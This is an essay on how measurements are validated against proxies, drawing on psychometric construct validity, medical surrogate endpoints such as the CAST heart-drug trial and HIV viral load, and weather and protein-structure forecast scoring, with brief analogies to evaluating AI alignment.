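Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the web of laws connecting a construct to other constructs and to observations. As researchers add to the network, they can come to trust a test more than the judgements they first checked it against, just as people came to trust thermoscopes over touch. Alfred Binet's intelligence test first won acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists would look for what was distorting the teachers' judgement or holding back the child's school work.

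Sometimes the network gives rough limits on how much of a score comes from the construct. Squaring the correlation between two measures gives the share of variation they have in common. Suppose a test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity. Then at least 16% of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant, and at most 84% can reflect creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success at a puzzle that demands creativity, then perhaps at least 36% of that variation does reflect creativity. Cronbach and Meehl call this lower limit tentative, because the test and the puzzle might share something other than creativity.

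When a prediction fails, however, the psychologist can't tell whether the test, the other measure or the theory is wrong. And if the theory is vague, its predictions may rarely fail. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a questionnaire scale developed on hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher on it than other hunters, and professional actors also scored high, as clinicians would have predicted. No ordinary criterion covers both groups, so the results suggest that some broader trait is involved. But experts asked about the hunters would predict a high score on this scale, on another one, or on both, so more than one result would fit their prediction.

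### Several traits, several methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a stricter check. Psychologists had mostly looked for agreement between measures of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske insisted that measures of different traits should also not correlate too strongly. A 1930s test of "social intelligence" had failed this check. By their figures, three of its subtests had an average correlation of 0.28 with each other but 0.36 with subtests of ordinary mental alertness, so there was little reason to think social intelligence was a separate trait.

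Any score reflects both the trait and the method of measuring it. Some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, and others choose the most flattering answer. To separate the trait from the method, Campbell and Fiske measured at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table.

In this invented example, a psychologist measures patience and generosity with a questionnaire. She also observes how long people will wait for a larger reward and how much of a sum of money they give away. The figures in brackets show how closely each measure's results agree when it is repeated.

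| | Patience, questionnaire | Generosity, questionnaire | Patience, observed | Generosity, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patience, questionnaire | (0.80) | | | |
| Generosity, questionnaire | 0.64 | (0.80) | | |
| Patience, observed | 0.32 | 0.00 | (0.64) | |
| Generosity, observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.00 | (0.64) |

The patience and generosity scores correlate at 0.64 because they come from the same questionnaire. How long people actually waited has zero correlation with how much money they gave away, and the patience score correlates twice as strongly with the generosity score as with observed patience. If she had only the questionnaire, she would see two reliable, correlated scores and might wrongly conclude that patient people are generous.

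I made the table by assuming that a habit of giving flattering answers accounts for 64% of the variation in each questionnaire score, the trait for 16%, and luck for the rest.

The habit affects both questionnaire scores equally, so the scores have a correlation of 0.64 even though the traits are unrelated. The habit is also stable, so people give much the same answers when they retake the questionnaire. A score can therefore have a reliability of 0.80 when only 16% of its variation comes from the trait.

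Campbell and Fiske look for four things in such a table. The invented questionnaire meets the first two requirements, which are that two measures of one trait should correlate well above zero, and more strongly than measures of different traits by different methods. It fails the other two, which are that two measures of one trait should correlate more strongly than two traits measured by the same method, and that the traits should relate to each other in the same way whichever method the psychologist uses.

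Real tests often did no better. In one study from the 1950s, people's attitudes to their fathers and to their bosses correlated at 0.64 when researchers interviewed them, which seemed to support the theory that people have a general attitude to authority. But attitudes to the boss measured by interview and by checklist correlated at −0.10. In another study, from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while their ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Experiments on laboratory animals showed a similar pattern. Hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when researchers measured both with an activity wheel, but hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box.

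As with thermometers, the check is more convincing when the methods are independent, and Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree. An alignment researcher who used one AI grader to score both a model's honesty and its harmlessness could easily mistake the effect of the grader's scoring tendencies for a link between the two traits.

In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack finds that few researchers quantify construct validity the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended more than half a century ago, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

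### Is a trait a quantity?

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell makes the more basic objection that a trait may not come in amounts, even though the test for it produces numbers. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by hardness, but the step from 3 to 4 needn't equal the step from 8 to 9. Anxiety could be similar, in that one person can be more anxious than another without there being any fact about how much more.

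Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, separates showing that an attribute is a quantity from building a procedure to measure it. He thinks psychologists skipped the first step. A 1946 definition made this easier by counting any assignment of numerals "according to rules" as measurement. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, calls the field pathological because its members accept without testing the hypothesis that psychological attributes are quantities, and don't notice that they have done so. He blames psychologists' desire to look scientific and, after the Second World War, their need to compete for research grants. Those motives might explain why the hypothesis went untested, but they don't show that it is false.

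Michell's preferred test, additive conjoint measurement, needs no numbers to start with. Suppose a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly rises with her ability plus the question's easiness. Suppose also that Ann is more likely to get question 2 right than Ben is to get question 1 right, and Ben is more likely to get question 3 right than Cal is to get question 2 right. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the shared terms shows that Ann must be more likely to get question 3 right than Cal is to get question 1 right. If she isn't, no amounts of ability and easiness can fit the results. Like Regnault's comparability, this check doesn't require knowing any true values.

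Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, concede much of the charge against classical test theory, which defines a person's true score as the average she would get over endless independent repetitions. Since nobody can run those repetitions, the theory is compatible with any data. But they defend item response models, which predict how likely a person is to answer each question correctly. In the simplest of these, the Rasch model,

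chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

In the Rasch model, someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and someone one unit more able has a 73% chance, wherever they are on the scale. People's actual answers can contradict this, and researchers do reject such models when they fit badly. Borsboom and Mellenbergh admit that checking the fit tests several assumptions at once, including that only one trait is involved and that the curve has the right shape. They see this as an example of Duhem's general point that hypotheses can't be tested in isolation, rather than a sign of pathology. They also argue that Michell's test has to allow for error, since people sometimes miss easy questions, and that the Rasch model is in effect a version of his test that allows for it.

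In his reply, *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell says he was accusing psychologists, not their models. In his 2008 paper, he adds that test developers typically throw out questions that fit badly, and could find questions to fit any model with enough effort. Regnault could likewise have made mercury thermometers look comparable by discarding every one that disagreed with the rest. Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right that item response models are testable, because the models can fail. But a good fit means little if the developer chose the questions to produce it.

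### What makes the scores vary

Borsboom and Mellenbergh also disagree with Cronbach and Meehl about what validity is. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), they and van Heerden argue that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets this standard, because heat makes the mercury expand. A test that fits every correlation in a network might not, if something that merely accompanies the trait causes the scores. They want researchers to study how the trait produces the answers instead of collecting more correlations.

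Cronbach and Meehl had recommended some research of this kind. For example, if pupils fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, watching them work will show that a low score doesn't just mean poor mathematics. It is much harder to trace how general intelligence produces a correct answer on a Latin test, or to show that general intelligence exists as a single thing. The causal definition makes clear what a valid test would be, but psychologists often can't tell whether they have one.

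Even if researchers knew what caused the test scores, they still wouldn't know whether equal differences in score reflect equal differences in the trait. *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* (Kellen et al., 2021) argues that psychology has progressed slowly partly because researchers ignored the problem of nomic measurement, which is that data alone can't determine the function connecting a trait to a score. The paper illustrates the problem with the history of thermometry. Suppose a course raises weak pupils' average score from 20 to 30 and strong pupils' from 70 to 78. The weak pupils have gained more points, but whether they have gained more ability depends on whether a point means the same at both ends of the scale. A different test could rank the groups in the same order but show the strong pupils gaining more, much as alcohol and mercury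 thermometers rank two baths in the same order but give different temperature gaps between them.

Psychologists may also find it harder than physicists to escape the circle. *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology* points out that most natural scientists can start from observations that different people agree on. Two psychologists can't look at a third person's anxiety the way two physicists can look at the same column of mercury.

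### Useful without an agreed meaning

A practical tester might reply that none of this matters if the scores predict something useful. The psychologist Anne Anastasi took roughly this view in a passage that Cronbach and Meehl quote, calling any claim that a test measures more than its criterion "pure speculation". On this view, a university can use an entrance test that predicts students' marks without settling what intelligence is.

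Intelligence testing gives this defence some support. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004), written for the centenary of Spearman's paper, counts research on cognitive abilities among the few branches of psychology whose findings have lasted. It reports wide agreement that general intelligence sits at the top of a hierarchy of abilities, and that measuring more specific abilities as well improves long-term forecasts of important social outcomes. People have found the tests useful for a century but have not settled what the tests measure. In 2008, Michell was still disputing whether anyone had shown that intelligence is a quantity.

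Predictions are least reliable when conditions change. Cronbach and Meehl note that a counsellor often has to predict how someone will behave in a situation where nobody has measured how test scores correlate with behaviour. The counsellor then needs some idea of what the test measures. Alignment researchers usually have the same problem, because they want to know how a new model will behave in situations that earlier models never encountered.

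People can also change their answers when something depends on the result. Cronbach and Meehl mention studies that compared scores when people were told to tell the truth with scores when they were told, "make yourself look good to an employer". A large difference limits what anyone can infer from the scores about a person's typical behaviour. A job applicant has a reason to flatter herself without being told to, and if she does so in the same way each time, her scores will still be reliable. In a Latin exam, she could easily do badly on purpose, but she would find it harder to fake a good result.

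Coaching raises a similar problem for tests of ability. If coaching improves a pupil's school work along with her score, the test may still be measuring her intellectual ability. If it improves only her score, the test has poor validity, and a teacher can find this out only by looking at how the pupil does outside the test.

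## Checking a proxy against the final outcome: surrogate endpoints in medicine

Psychologists can't observe intelligence directly, but doctors can count deaths to find out whether a heart drug keeps people alive. This takes many patients and a long time. Suppose a drug cuts the yearly risk of dying from 4% to 3%. In a one-year trial with 500 patients on the drug and 500 on a placebo (a dummy treatment), researchers would expect 15 deaths in the drug group and 20 in the placebo group, and chance alone often produces a gap that big.

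Medical researchers often use a *surrogate endpoint*, a quick measure that takes the place of a final outcome such as death. Blood pressure, for example, can change within weeks, and every patient has a reading. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, also give tumour shrinkage and cholesterol as examples, and explain that surrogates are meant to make trials cheaper and shorter. Doctors learned which surrogates to trust by comparing them with final outcomes, and some proved unreliable.

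### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and electrical system. Many survivors then have extra beats, in which the heart contracts before it has filled with blood. Survivors with extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and the beats can turn into a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. A drug that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to prevent some of the deaths.

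Flecainide and encainide suppressed them well. US regulators had approved flecainide in 1985 for a different and more dangerous rhythm disturbance. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, early safety data had linked the drug to new rhythm problems, especially in people with heart disease, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 partly to address this.

The trial recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Each first tried one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients. Only these patients, whom the drugs seemed to help, went on to the main comparison, which randomly assigned each of them to either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo.

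The random assignment was essential because patients whose extra beats respond to a drug may already have healthier hearts. If they had outlived the patients who didn't respond, a doctor might have credited the drug with a difference that was there before treatment.

The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial in April 1989, after patients had been in it for ten months on average. By then, 56 of 730 patients on either drug had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or 8.3% against 3.5%. Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, and other heart problems killed 17 and 5, respectively.

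That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. A doctor with 20 such patients would have seen their heartbeats become regular and then perhaps lost two of them instead of one. The second death would hardly have been surprising among people who had recently had a heart attack. Only a large comparison with untreated patients could show that the drugs were killing people.

Moricizine stayed in the trial longer. According to Veeva's study record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the investigators stopped that part early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

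Philosophers of medicine usually cite the trial as proof that statistics are a better guide to treatment than reasoning about mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts Bennett Holman's objection that the drug industry's financial interests distorted the evidence, so the case can't show that mechanistic reasoning as such is inferior. Holman may be right about why doctors believed in the drugs, but they still needed the death counts to learn that they were wrong.

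### Why a good predictor can mislead

The doctors' reasoning assumed a simple causal chain:

damaged heart → extra beats → death.

If this is the only route to death, a drug that stops the extra beats breaks the chain. But extra beats would predict death just as well if the damage caused both separately:

damaged heart → extra beats, and damaged heart → death.

In that case, suppressing the beats doesn't improve survival. Similarly, yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, so scrubbing the fingers doesn't prevent the cancer.

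The second diagram can't be the whole explanation for the trial, because it predicts equal numbers of deaths in the two groups. The drugs must also have had their own route to death:

drug → fewer extra beats, and drug → death.

Nobody knew in 1991 what this route was. The two groups had similar numbers of non-fatal heart attacks and rhythm problems, so the drugs may have made these events more lethal without making them more common. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* says that doctors later attributed the deaths to scarred muscle and to parts of the heart that still received too little blood.

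Fleming and DeMets classified the ways a surrogate can fail, and the National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reproduces their diagram. The surrogate may not be on the causal path from the disease to the outcome. It may be on only one of several paths, so a treatment can block that path without affecting the others. The treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease, such as toxicity. A treatment may also work by a path that bypasses the surrogate, so a good drug can look useless when judged by the surrogate.

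### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice published a formal test in the same year as the first results from the heart trial. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, wanted a surrogate to support at least one inference: if two treatments have the same effect on the surrogate, they have the same effect on the true outcome, and if they differ on one they differ on the other. His main condition is

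λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t)).

Here λ is the rate at which patients die at time t, S(t) is the history of surrogate readings up to then, and x is the treatment. The equation means that once you know a patient's surrogate readings, you learn nothing more about her risk of dying from knowing which treatment she got. Prentice also required the surrogate to give some information about death, since otherwise a random number could qualify.

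An invented trial shows what the condition rules out. On placebo, half the patients have extra beats. On the drug, only a tenth do.

| | Share with extra beats | Deaths among those with extra beats | Deaths among those without | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 50% | 10% | 4% | 7.0% |
| Drug that meets the condition | 10% | 10% | 4% | 4.6% |
| Drug that fails it | 10% | 10% | 8% | 8.2% |

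With the first drug, the fall in deaths is due entirely to the fall in extra beats. The second drug suppresses the beats equally well but doubles the death rate among patients without extra beats, so more people die than on placebo. Even on the second drug, patients with extra beats die more often than patients without, so a researcher who checked only whether extra beats predict death would find that they do in every row.

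The condition applies to a surrogate paired with a particular treatment, so a surrogate that meets it for one treatment may fail it for another. Prentice thought blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in comparisons of drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not in comparisons of drugs that lower cholesterol. The number of cigarettes people smoke might stand in for lung cancer in a comparison of two anti-smoking courses, but it would be useless for testing a pill meant to prevent lung cancer in people who keep smoking.

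Even a sensible surrogate can be hard to define. Prentice considered using diagnoses of "advanced" breast cancer in place of deaths when comparing screening programmes. The definition has to be broad enough that women outside it have almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that women inside it face the same risk whether or not they were screened. Broadening the definition makes the second requirement harder to meet, because it brings in milder cancers that screening may catch at a more treatable stage.

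Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about his own idea. In a large American trial of heart disease prevention, one group had clearly better blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol than the other, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not appear. He suggested that lowering a risk factor may take years to help and may never fully undo the earlier damage.

Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that the condition is also not straightforward to verify, and that it matches Prentice's own definition of a surrogate only when the endpoints are binary, such as dead or alive. Researchers have to establish that the treatment has *no* remaining effect once the surrogate is accounted for, and a small trial can miss an effect that exists. A trial big enough to be convincing would have to count so many deaths that it would hardly need a surrogate, but the surrogate could then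 be used in later trials of similar treatments.

### Comparing effects across trials

Statisticians later took up the more practical question of whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also save more lives. To answer it, they need many trials that measured both the surrogate and the final outcome. They plot each trial as a point on a graph, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the outcome on the other. If the points lie close to a line, researchers can use the line to predict a new treatment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate.

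This is a much harder test than asking whether patients with better readings live longer. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that candidate surrogates usually pass when researchers compare patients, but less often when they compare trials. Patients with better readings may live longer because something else, such as their general health, improves both the reading and their survival. The treatment may also affect survival directly. And doctors may act on the surrogate by switching drugs when they see a tumour growing, so that survival depends partly on the second drug.

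*Correlation Between Periprocedural Myocardial Infarction, Mortality, and Quality of Life* applies the method to procedures that restore blood flow to the heart, testing whether heart attacks around the time of the procedure could stand in for later deaths. In 12 trials with 11,549 patients, a treatment's effect on these heart attacks accounted for 72% of the variation in its effect on deaths from all causes, which passed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. But with so few trials, the margin of error ran from 25% to 84%, so these heart attacks could be either a poor surrogate or a good one.

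For deaths from heart disease alone, which nine trials had reported, the figure was 31%, and the relationship was not statistically significant. This is odd, because if the heart attacks were causing the deaths, the link ought to be clearest for deaths from heart disease. The fitted line for all deaths has another awkward feature. It is

ratio of death rates = −0.40 + 1.81 × ratio of heart attack risks.

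When two treatments cause the same number of heart attacks, the second ratio is 1, and the line predicts 1.41 times as many deaths with one treatment as with the other. But Prentice wanted equal effects on the surrogate to imply equal effects on the outcome. The line is only a rough fit, but these results suggest that passing a numerical threshold isn't enough.

### HIV viral load

The heart trial soon affected AIDS research. Thomas Fleming used it as a warning at an Institute of Medicine meeting on evaluating AIDS drugs, according to the Pink Sheet's *Surrogate Endpoints for AIDS Drugs*. He told the panel that they needed to establish that an improvement in the surrogate was accompanied by a benefit to the patient.

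Researchers had two main candidate surrogates, the number of CD4 cells (immune cells that HIV destroys) and viral load (the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was already using both for *accelerated approval*, a route it introduced in 1992 for serious diseases. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* explains that a surrogate used for accelerated approval only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, while one used for full approval must already be known to predict one. After accelerated approval, the company has to run further trials. Until 1997, an HIV drug had to delay illness or death to win full approval.

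In July 1997 the FDA held a two-day public hearing on whether viral load was good enough for full approval. The patient advocate Jules Levin attended, and his account describes about ten speakers going through 10 to 15 studies (Levin, 1997). One statistician had combined eight trials, with more than 1,000 patients on one, two or three drugs. The more a treatment lowered viral load, the more it slowed the disease, and even small reductions helped. A tenfold fall in viral load went with a 57% lower risk of progression in the trials of one drug, but with a 90% lower risk in another trial, over a longer period.

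Levin also reported technical problems. Laboratories differed in reliability, and the two main brands of test gave different values, as alcohol and mercury thermometers do between their fixed points. In some patients the CD4 count fell along with viral load, which should not happen if the patient is getting better. More than 99% of the virus is in lymph tissue, where a blood test can't measure it, although two recent studies of strong drug combinations had found that the virus declined in both blood and lymph tissue.

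The committee accepted viral load anyway. The FDA's *Antiretroviral Drugs Using Plasma HIV RNA Measurements* cites several analyses of more than 5,000 patients, in which early falls in viral load were associated with fewer deaths and less illness across different stages of the disease and different treatments. Drugs could now get accelerated approval by lowering viral load for about 24 weeks and full approval by keeping it down for at least 48, as long as CD4 counts were consistent with the result. Seachrist quotes the committee's chair, who called the data "extraordinarily strong" but insisted on further studies after approval.

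Regulators had moved quickly. In 1996 an FDA official told Levin that viral load still needed to be validated, and at the hearing the same official said that it now had been. The agency published draft guidance in 1999 and the final version in 2002.

Prentice's stricter condition was harder to check, even here. Among one group of HIV patients, those on combination therapy developed AIDS at a fifth of the rate of the others. After statisticians adjusted for viral load and CD4 count, the rate was 0.81 times that of the others, roughly as expected if the therapy worked through those two markers. But the margin of error on the 0.81 ran from 0.18 to 3.6, so the therapy could have had a large effect beyond the two markers, good or bad.

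Viral load succeeded where extra heartbeats failed for three reasons. Biologists had a much stronger reason to place it on the causal path, since the virus causes the disease. The evidence came from several drugs and combinations, so the side effects of any one drug were less likely to distort the results. Researchers could also compare viral load with many outcomes, because so many patients in the early trials became ill or died.

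That last condition soon disappeared, because combination therapy reduced AIDS-related illness so much that the FDA no longer considered it feasible to require a trial with clinical outcomes for every full approval. If researchers had waited until the drugs worked well before checking the surrogate, they would have had far fewer deaths to check it against.

### Approvals that nobody followed up

Regulators now accept many surrogates with much weaker support. MDedge reports that researchers searched for studies that pooled trials to test the surrogates used in more than three dozen chronic diseases other than cancer. They found none for 59% of the surrogates.

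Cancer drugs have the best-documented record. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) followed 90 accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2020, each for one use of a drug. By late 2024, trials had shown that patients lived longer in 27 cases and had failed to show it in 30. The effect on survival was still unknown in the other 33, often because the trial had no comparison group or had not run long enough. The FDA had converted 51 of the 90 to regular approval, but only 25 of those had evidence of longer survival, and the agency had relied on surrogates again for the other 26.

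*Study: Most nononcology accelerated approval pivotal trials use surrogate endpoints* (Craven, 2025) reports a similar pattern outside cancer, on a smaller scale. Of 19 conversions to regular approval, 10 relied on surrogates. Ian Liu, who led the research, points out that the FDA can't require another trial after conversion, and the company has little reason to run one that might go badly.

Many approvals based on surrogate endpoints don't require a later trial to check the final outcome. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, describes a study of 385 cancer approvals between 2006 and 2025. The share relying mainly on survival fell from 40% in the first five years to 18.7% in the last five, while the share relying on response rate (how many patients' tumours shrink) rose from 10% to 42.6%. In recent years, most surrogate-based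 approvals were regular ones, which don't require a confirmatory trial.

When researchers check a drug's effect on the final outcome, they often find no benefit. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* (Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad, 2024) counted 392 cancer drug approvals from 2006 to 2023. Researchers later tested 147 of them for a survival benefit and found a benefit in 38. Another 130 were still untested. Companies also have good reason to develop the drugs that move an accepted surrogate most. This risks Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once people optimise it.

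The other drugs may still be useful, since a drug can make patients feel better without lengthening their lives, and a trial can miss a small benefit. Waiting for more evidence also delays access to drugs that do lengthen lives. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave older Americans about 76,000 extra years of life, although three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of them. But years after regulators approve a drug, doctors and patients often still can't tell whether it helps people live longer or feel better.

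### How medicine can recover from a bad surrogate

Researchers can discover these mistakes because they eventually learn which patients died, whatever the surrogate showed. In the heart trial, this took less than a year of follow-up on average. Alignment researchers have no comparable outcome they could safely wait for.

Medicine also has many largely independent cases. One patient's death doesn't make another's more likely, so two groups of about 750 patients were enough to reveal a difference that no single doctor could have noticed. Trials of different drugs also give researchers independent checks on the surrogate itself. Researchers still have to be careful about extending a result to new kinds of cases. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 reassessment, accepts the warning against flecainide for people who have had a heart attack, but argues that doctors wrongly extended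 it to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial didn't study.

Finally, a medical field can recover from a mistake like this. The two drugs killed dozens of people in the trial, and probably more outside it, since doctors could already prescribe them. But the harm stopped growing once doctors acted on the results, and the nearly 700 trial patients who had survived on the drugs could stop taking them.

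## Scoring against answers nobody knew: weather forecasts and blind contests

Cancer researchers may wait years to learn whether a drug lengthens lives, but a weather forecaster knows by the next day whether it rained. This ground truth is easy to get, and it can't influence the forecast because nobody has it when the forecast goes out. Forecasters still have to combine right and wrong forecasts into a score, and an early attempt to do so failed badly.

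### Finley's tornadoes

In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued regular forecasts of whether conditions favoured tornadoes in each of 18 districts. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, adds up the results:

| | Tornado followed | No tornado followed |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley published the percentage of forecasts that were correct, which for the whole season was (28 + 2,680)/2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

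Gilbert's remedy was to leave out the correct "no tornado" forecasts, which are easy when tornadoes are rare. He divided the hits by all the occasions on which there was a tornado, a forecast of one, or both:

28 / (28 + 72 + 23) = 28/123 = 0.23.

Someone who never forecasts a tornado now scores zero, but the ratio still depends on how common the event is. In a town where it rains four days out of five, a forecaster who predicts rain every day scores 0.8. Gilbert therefore proposed a second version that subtracts the hits expected by chance. If Finley had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random, he would have hit about 1.8 of the 51 tornado occasions. Subtracting 1.8 from both the top and the bottom of the fraction gives 0.22.

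The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce offered another solution that year in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. He imagined a forecaster who knows the answer on a share s of occasions and guesses on the rest. Suppose a share g of the guesses are "tornado". When a tornado is coming, the forecaster says so s + (1 − s)g of the time. When none is coming, he gives a false alarm (1 − s)g of the time. The difference between the two is s, however often he guesses "tornado". For Finley, it is

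28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.52.

By this measure, Finley did as well as someone who knew the answer 52% of the time and guessed the rest of the time. A forecaster who always says "tornado" or never says it scores zero, and random guessing scores zero on average.

Peirce's score also has a weakness. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados* notes that when an event is rare, the score depends almost entirely on the share of events the forecaster catches. A forecaster who caught 45 of the 51 tornadoes but gave 500 false alarms would beat Finley by 0.70 to 0.52 on Peirce's score, but lose by 0.06 to 0.22 on Gilbert's corrected ratio. Choosing between the scores requires knowing how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed tornado. Peirce saw this, and gave a formula for the average profit from a prediction. The meteorologist Wladimir Köppen thought it almost as impossible to express a forecast's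 worth in a single number "as to estimate the value of a person or a nation".

Even the hits and misses depended on how Finley defined them, because he counted a tornado only if its path lay clearly within the district. When a critic rescored his June 1885 forecasts with neighbouring districts included, Gilbert's first ratio rose from 0.21 to 0.40. Finley also admitted that his tornado reports were incomplete, so some of his false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported.

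Still, the main error lasted only a few months. Finley had published his counts, so Gilbert and Peirce could rescore the forecasts without making any of their own. Meteorologists still use Gilbert's and Peirce's scores, mostly under names given by later researchers who reinvented them.

### Making honesty pay

A plain "tornado" or "no tornado" forecast doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Forecasters can also misreport what they believe to get a better score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters were "playing the system", since it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather.

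Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, asked for probabilities instead. For each possible outcome, his score takes the difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it didn't), squares it, and adds up the squares. The final score is the average over all forecasts. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain gets

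(0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18 if it rains, and

(0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98 if it stays dry.

Now suppose she believes that the chance of rain is p but announces f. The score she should expect is

2p(1 − f)² + 2(1 − p)f² = 2p(1 − p) + 2(f − p)².

She can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero when she announces exactly what she believes, and positive otherwise. If she believes the chance of rain is 70%, she expects a score of 0.42 for saying 70%, 0.50 for saying 50%, and 0.60 for saying 100%. The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the gap between the announced chance of rain and what happened, she would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would score better by exaggerating.

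Brier's score also shows that Finley knew something about tornadoes, though yes-or-no forecasts were a poor way to express it. If we treat each of his forecasts as a claim of certainty, he scores 0.068, where lower is better. Never forecasting a tornado scores 0.036. But tornadoes followed 28% of his "tornado" forecasts and only 0.9% of the others. Had he known those percentages from earlier seasons and announced them instead, he would have scored 0.031. That is slightly better than the 0.036 he would have scored by either never forecasting a tornado or announcing the average risk of 1.8% every time.

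As these figures show, someone with no skill can get very close to a perfect Brier score when the event is rare. The score means little until you compare it with the score of a simple strategy. Brier did this for ten real rain forecasts, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. An honest forecaster can also be wrong about how much she knows. In a longer series that Brier examined, it rained only about half the time when the forecast gave a chance of 80% or more.

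### The protein contest

Biologists arranged to test their predictions the way weather forecasts are tested, against answers that nobody knew yet. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists need the shape to understand what the protein does. They can read the sequence of amino acids easily, but finding the shape by experiment is slow and sometimes fails. By the early 1990s, several groups were reporting rapid progress in computing the shape from the sequence. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues recall in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that the methods did much worse in practice, and that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", in which researchers predicted structures they already knew.

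In 1994 a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland started a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), which has run every two years since. The organisers collect protein sequences from laboratories that have not yet released the proteins' structures and, in some cases, have not finished solving them. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, contestants typically have three weeks to submit a prediction. Assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures, knowing each team only by a number.

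Predictions for proteins with no known relatives were essentially random in the first round and only slightly better in the second.

From its third round, the contest used a score called GDT-TS. A computer lays the predicted structure over the real one and finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom). The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 40, 60, 80 and 90 scores 67.5.

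GDT-TS reflects how useful a biologist would find a partly correct model much better than the obvious alternative, root-mean-square error, which squares the distances, averages them and takes the square root. Suppose a model places 90 of 100 amino acids perfectly and the other ten, a loose tail, 30 ångströms from their correct positions. Its root-mean-square error is about 9.5 ångströms, the same as for a model in which every amino acid is 9.5 ångströms out of place. On GDT-TS, the first model scores 90 and the second scores zero.

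Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide to the scores. A random model scores about 20, and a model that scores 50 has the right overall shape. Above 80 the details are increasingly right too, and above 95 a model is as accurate as one built from experimental data. Contestants could therefore see how far their models were from experimental accuracy, as well as how they ranked.

Scores improved up to the fifth round, in 2002, and then hardly changed until the twelfth, in 2016. Nobody could hide the lack of progress by choosing easier proteins or a more lenient measure. In 2018 several groups used neural networks to predict the distances between amino acids, and the best scores on hard proteins rose from around 40 to over 60. The winner was AlphaFold, a new entrant from the AI company DeepMind.

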